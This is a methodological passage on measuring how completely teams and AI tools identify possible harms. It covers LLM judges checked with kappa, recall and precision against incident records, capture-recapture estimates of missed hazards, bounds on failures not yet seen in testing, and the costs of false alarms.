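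A harm can also score well for novelty because it makes no sense, or because the rater hasn't read about it, as may have happened with over-reliance on the companion chatbot. Plausibility is a better check on novelty than likelihood is, because a rare harm can still be plausible. A team looking for unexpected harms should pick out those that score well on both novelty and plausibility, then use severity to decide which to deal with first.

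### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of harms without getting tired, but researchers need to check it against people. Nahar and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each of 240 stories had certain qualities. Three researchers first worked out the definitions on 20 stories, and one of them then judged 30 more for comparison with the model:

| Quality | Kappa between researcher and GPT-4o |
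|---|---|
| Concrete | 1.00 |
| Surprising | 0.94 |
| Relevant | 0.84 |
| Severe | 0.48 |

Whenever GPT-4o and the researcher disagreed about severity, GPT-4o had rated an ordinary story severe and the researcher had not. These errors inflated the share of ordinary stories rated severe, so the real gap was probably wider than the reported one, which was 99% of sticky stories against 68% of ordinary ones.

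The perfect score for concreteness was easier to reach because nearly all the sticky stories were concrete and hardly any of the ordinary ones were. All four judgements were yes or no, which Nahar and colleagues say can detect only large differences, so the check does not show that GPT-4o could rank ten severe harms. One researcher supplied all the human answers, so a high kappa shows that the model agreed with that person. A wheelchair user or a building manager might have answered differently.

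Researchers should report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, instead of plain agreement for automated judges. For RiskLens, people agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of comparisons. If both had preferred RiskLens's choice about 86% of the time, chance alone would have produced 76% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.42.

### Time spent and coded remarks

Some researchers look for signs that people are thinking hard, whatever they write down. Nahar and colleagues recorded the time that participants spent on each task and searched the transcripts of what they said aloud for six signs of "critical reflection":

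- questioning an assumption
- considering several points of view
- connecting a story to a wider system or a past incident
- expressing surprise
- revising an idea while talking
- planning a change

Two coders agreed well on these signs (kappa = 0.72). Seventeen participants expressed surprise, 15 of them in the group with sticky stories. Nine people in that group made connections to wider systems or past incidents, compared with four in the other. Only people with sticky stories questioned assumptions, considered several points of view or revised their ideas.

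The result for surprise is hard to interpret because the researchers had designed the sticky stories to be surprising. A reader's "Oh, wow" shows that the story worked as intended, but not that the reader then thought about their own product. The group with sticky stories also spent twice as long thinking aloud, so they had more time to say something that counted. Each sign counted only once per person, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. The coders could probably also tell from the transcripts which kind of story a person had read.

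Time spent is an even weaker sign. Nahar and colleagues note that a long session can mean confusion, and that thinking aloud can change how people approach a task and make them seem more engaged than they would be at work. A stated plan is more informative because someone can check later whether people followed it.

None of these signs shows that people identified better harms, and the researchers did not rate the harms that participants wrote. Ratings would let them check whether people who showed more signs of reflection also listed more plausible or more severe harms than others who read the same kind of story.

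## Estimating which harms were missed

A count or a rating describes the harms on a list, but a team also needs to know what the list left out. Two measures from research on search engines separate these questions:

recall = real harms on the list / all the real harms the system would cause

precision = real harms on the list / all the entries on the list

Suppose an engineer lists ten harms of the lift scheduler, six of them are real, and the scheduler would cause 24 in total. Precision is 60% and recall is 25%. In practice nobody knows the total, because no complete list of a system's harms exists before release. There may never be one, since some harms never come to light. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that little is left to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks may still be high when red-teaming identifies none.

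Safety engineers have had this problem for decades. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, observed that people often criticised hazard analyses as incomplete, although hardly anyone had tested the methods scientifically. Suokas proposed three measures:

- **Reliability** is the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that one person or team found.
- **Coverage** is similar, but counts only the hazards that a method is designed to look for.
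- **Validity** is the share of the hazards in accident reports that a method had identified.

Twenty-five years later, STPA's developers still wrote in *An STPA Primer* (2013) that few of the traditional methods had been scientifically evaluated.

### Later incidents as the answer key

Validity is the closest of the three to recall, but it depends on accidents that have already happened. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. For each incident, they judged which contributing causes four methods, including FMEA, would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. The overall score was 0.55, with 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human causes and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors were among the hardest causes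 to identify.

These scores are probably too high. Nobody ran the analyses, and the assessors already knew how each accident had happened. Someone who knows that a valve stuck can easily believe that any competent analyst would have asked about it.

For AI, researchers have compared incidents with what developers or companies wrote. Rao and colleagues' comparison of model cards and incidents shows which categories of harm developers neglect, but not whether any developer foresaw what their own model later did. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the companies involved and checked each against the risks the company had described to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 44.8% of cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms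 to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

Companies have to disclose only risks that would matter to an investor, so a company may have foreseen a risk that it didn't disclose. The study is more useful here for showing how much a score depends on the matching rule. When Allmendinger and colleagues sorted risks into 24 types, half of the incidents had no matching disclosure, before or after the event. The share fell to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match. Under a loose rule, a company that had warned of inaccurate chatbot answers could get credit for foreseeing that a change to its search engine would reduce traffic to independent news sites.

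Incident records are also incomplete. The databases favour sudden, public events, as Li and colleagues found with generative AI, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' study. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats its figures from incident databases as lower-bound estimates. When researchers score a method against such records, it gets no credit for finding slow or private harms that the records omit.

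### Hiding the incident from the people who are tested

Researchers can reduce hindsight by giving people a system that has already caused an incident and not telling them what happened. A test of this kind could work as follows:

1. The researchers choose several systems with known incidents.
2. They describe each system as its developers would have done before release, without its name.
3. They randomly assign people to different elicitation methods, and everyone lists harms.
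4. A judge who does not know which method produced a list decides whether it contains the incident, using a rule fixed in advance.

The score is the share of incidents that people foresaw. For the lift scheduler, the rule might require an entry to mention both the delayed repairs and someone who depends on a little-used lift, so "late repairs" alone would not pass.

The second step is harder than it looks, because whoever writes the description already knows which harm occurred. Mentioning that the building has only one accessible lift makes the harm much easier to identify, but without that fact people could only guess at it. The fairest rule is probably to include whatever the original developers knew or could easily have found out.

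Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a test much like this while learning STPA. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes workshops in which randomly formed groups of two to eight analysed two real systems from the nuclear industry. Both systems had flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to events. The groups learned about these only after handing in their results. Every group identified real flaws, and groups of about four or more were the most consistent.

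This is encouraging, but Thomas does not report what share of the flaws each group found, and no group analysed the same systems with another method. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The choice of systems favours STPA because the test covers only flaws that teams using standard techniques had missed. A fairer test would include flaws that those techniques had caught.

The torpedo experiment on premortems was better designed in this respect, because teams trained in two different methods assessed the same real project. AI LEGO's test plans came from real incidents, so its reviewers' lists could be scored in the same way, by checking how many included the original incident.

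Language models are harder to test because the incident may be in their training data. A high score would then reflect recall rather than prediction, and removing the name does little to disguise a famous case. The safest approach is to use only incidents that became public after the model's training data ends, and to turn off its web access. This leaves researchers with fewer incidents, and they need a fresh set for each new model. Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens on products from a later period than its training data, but they scored whether it retrieved relevant past incidents, not whether it predicted new ones.

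Safeguards are easier to test against incidents than lists of possible harms are, because a filter either flags a conversation or doesn't, so the result depends less on how generous the judge is. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected problematic conversations from reported incidents, checked whether moderation software would have stopped them, and found a significant gap in protection.

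### Pooling what everyone found

Waiting for incidents to reveal what was missed can take years. A quicker substitute is to pool everything that all the people and methods found, remove duplicates and invalid entries, and treat the result as the full list. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's "recall" for FMEA, fault trees and STPA was calculated against such a list.

A pooled score depends on who else took part. If an engineer finds 10 real harms and the pool contains 20, the engineer's recall is 50%. If a building manager joins and adds 10 new harms to the pool, the engineer's recall drops to 33%, although the engineer's list has not changed. As long as the pool contains only real harms, pooled recall is never lower than true recall, because the pool leaves out any harms that everyone missed.

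In usability inspection, experts look through software for features that would give users trouble. Rex Hartson and colleagues call recall "thoroughness" and precision "validity", so their "validity" is different from Suokas's measure. Usability researchers can check their pool by watching people use the software. Nobody can run the equivalent test for the lift scheduler, because it would mean leaving wheelchair users to depend on a neglected lift.

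Researchers make similar counts in studies of software threat modelling, in which engineers list the ways an attacker could harm a system. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students use STRIDE, Microsoft's method based on six types of threat, and measured valid threats per hour, incorrect threats and overlooked threats. Counting overlooked threats requires a reference list. Experts may be able to write a fairly complete list for a small program with known components, but a product's possible effects on society are open-ended.

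### How many reviewers would be enough?

If each reviewer finds only part of the list, a team might ask how many it needs. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed a simple model for usability problems:

found(n) = N(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Here *N* is the number of problems that exist, *n* is the number of reviewers, and *p* is the chance that one reviewer finds a given problem. Each reviewer misses a problem with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* reviewers working independently all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

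Suppose the lift scheduler has 40 harms and each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any of them. The second column of the table gives the model's predictions. In the third column, the average is still 30%, but half of the harms are obvious (55%) and the other half obscure (5%):

| Reviewers | Found, all harms equally hard | Found, half obvious and half obscure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
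| 2 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| 10 | 38.9 | 28.0 |

In the second column, five reviewers find 83% of the harms, and a team could reasonably stop there. In the third, they find 60%, and nearly all the harms they miss are obscure. The third column is more realistic for unexpected harms, which by definition few people think of. If a harm depends on a fact that none of the reviewers knows, its *p* is zero, and adding more reviewers who don't know that fact won't help find it.

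Usability researchers have repeatedly found that experts who inspect the same software report largely different problems. In the simple version of the lift example, two reviewers would be expected to find 20.4 harms together, with only 3.6 found by both. Little overlap is therefore a sign that many harms remain to be found, and a good reason to ask more people.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists use overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some fish, tag them and release them, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. For two lists with n₁ and n₂ harms, of which *m* are on both, the same reasoning gives

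N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied this to two companies competing for a British defence contract. Both had analysed the hazards of the same proposed equipment, which would be fitted to a land vehicle or similar platform. Independent safety auditors matched the companies' hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end. The halfway figures below leave out some optional features that the project later abandoned.

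| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| First company's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Second company's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by either company | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimate at the end was that the companies had missed about one hazard between them. Caseley and colleagues think the analysis had probably matured. But the estimated total also fell by almost a third, and so many hazards are unlikely to have disappeared. Some of the change may come from the matching, since a different auditor did it the second time, without seeing the first results.

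Deciding whether two hazards match takes judgement. One company wrote "human error" where the other listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. One wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high noise level", which could also refer to the risk of the enemy hearing the equipment. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55. The unmatched hazards were useful regardless of the total. One company had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed poor ventilation, both of which seem obvious in hindsight.

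### What the crowd and GPT-3 both missed

AHA!'s crowd workers and GPT-3 answered the same vignettes, so their answers can serve as the two catches. Buçinca and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is only an illustration. For the system that scans employees' emails, the crowd found an average of 13.67 subcategories of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3 found 14.08. Together they found 19.17:

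m = 13.67 + 14.08 − 19.17 = 8.58

N ≈ 13.67 × 14.08 / 8.58 = 22.4

By this estimate, the two sources found about 85% of the subcategories and missed about three per stakeholder. The same calculation gives 82% for loans, 85% for disease diagnosis, 86% for social media and 94% for hiring. These figures use averages over stakeholders, so doing the calculation separately for each stakeholder could give slightly different results.

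The estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that a harm found in one catch is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Obvious harms turn up in both, which inflates *m* and shrinks N. In the lift example with obvious and obscure harms, two reviewers find 12 harms each and have 6.1 in common, so the formula gives a total of 23.6. This implies that they have found 76% of the harms, but the true total is 40, so they have found 45%.

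The crowd and GPT-3 were not independent either. GPT-3 had learned from text that people wrote, and the researchers had shown it a few of their own examples of harms. AHA!'s vignettes also steered both sources away from harms caused by a system that works as planned. A harm that both sources overlook for the same reason does not appear in *m*, n₁ or n₂. The calculation counts subcategories, which the researchers drew up from these same answers, so a kind of harm that nobody mentioned for any of the five systems has no subcategory and cannot be counted as missed.

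Choosing two very different sources can still produce a bad estimate. If an engineer lists only technical harms and a tenant lists only harms to daily life, they may share one entry out of 20, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. Unless the sources were looking for different things, a team can treat a high estimate as a warning to keep looking, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop.

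### Failures that have not yet appeared in testing

Once a system is running, a team can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new failure mode. The Good-Turing method does this by dividing the number of failure modes seen exactly once by the number of tests. If ten failure modes have each appeared once in 500 tests, the chance of finding a new one in the next test is about 2%.

A developer who checks this figure after every session and stops as soon as it looks good may be stopping because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. On recorded sessions of coding agents, this limit was tighter than a simple Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checks.

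The guarantee covers only the frequency of the remaining failures, not their severity. If the limit is 1% and the product handles 10,000 sessions a day, up to about 100 sessions a day could contain a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. The tests must also resemble real use, or the developer must know how they differ and correct for it. Someone must also recognise a failure when it happens. For example, a tester who compares the lift scheduler's rankings with its trip counts would mark every ranking correct.

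### The cost of false alarms

A tool can raise recall by listing almost everything, but this lowers precision. Suppose it gives the lift team 200 entries, ten of which are real harms the team had missed. At half a minute per entry, the team spends 100 minutes reading, or ten minutes per real harm. That is time well spent if one of the harms is a man trapped in a lift, but only if the team is still paying attention when it reaches that entry. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary safeguards and make people less willing to read the next list.

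Nonsensical entries are the easiest to deal with because a reader can usually dismiss them at a glance. They made up 86% of the AHA! completions that the researchers judged not meaningful. Entries that sound sensible take longer to assess, and people get little help with them. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) notes that none of the earlier threat analysis experiments it discusses studied how to help people decide whether a listed threat was valid.

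Some threats may be described too vaguely to judge. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team in the car industry used STRIDE and listed 27 threats. The researchers judged 12 correct and none incorrect, but the other 15 lacked the detail needed to tell. Precision is 100% if these 15 are left out and 44% if they count as failures. A second team, using a version of the method that concentrates on important threats, listed 13 threats, all correct, which is one more confirmed threat than the first team had.

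Reviewers may also disagree about what a harm is. Farsight suggested that students who do not use a maths tutor might feel left behind. Wang and colleagues report that some participants thought such effects on non-users were crucial, while others thought a product could not be blamed for harm to people who never used it. Whether this entry counts as a real harm or a false alarm therefore depends on who reviews it.

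Waiting to see which harms occur does not reliably show whether a team's predictions were right, because a team that foresees a harm may prevent it. If the lift team sets a three-day deadline for repairing accessible lifts and nobody gets trapped, the entry that led to the deadline looks like a false alarm. Incident records can also understate recall. If a team foresees nine of ten harms and prevents those nine, only the tenth will appear in its records. Its recall measured against those records is zero, although it foresaw 90% of the harms.

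The team can avoid part of this problem by defining a real harm as one that would have happened if nobody had acted, and by looking for evidence before it acts. For the lift scheduler, the team could use old repair records to work out how long the accessible lifts would have waited under the new ranking. It could also look at another property company that ranks by usage and has no deadline. Neither check is available for a harm like landlords fitting fewer accessible lifts in new buildings, which would take years to appear and have several causes.
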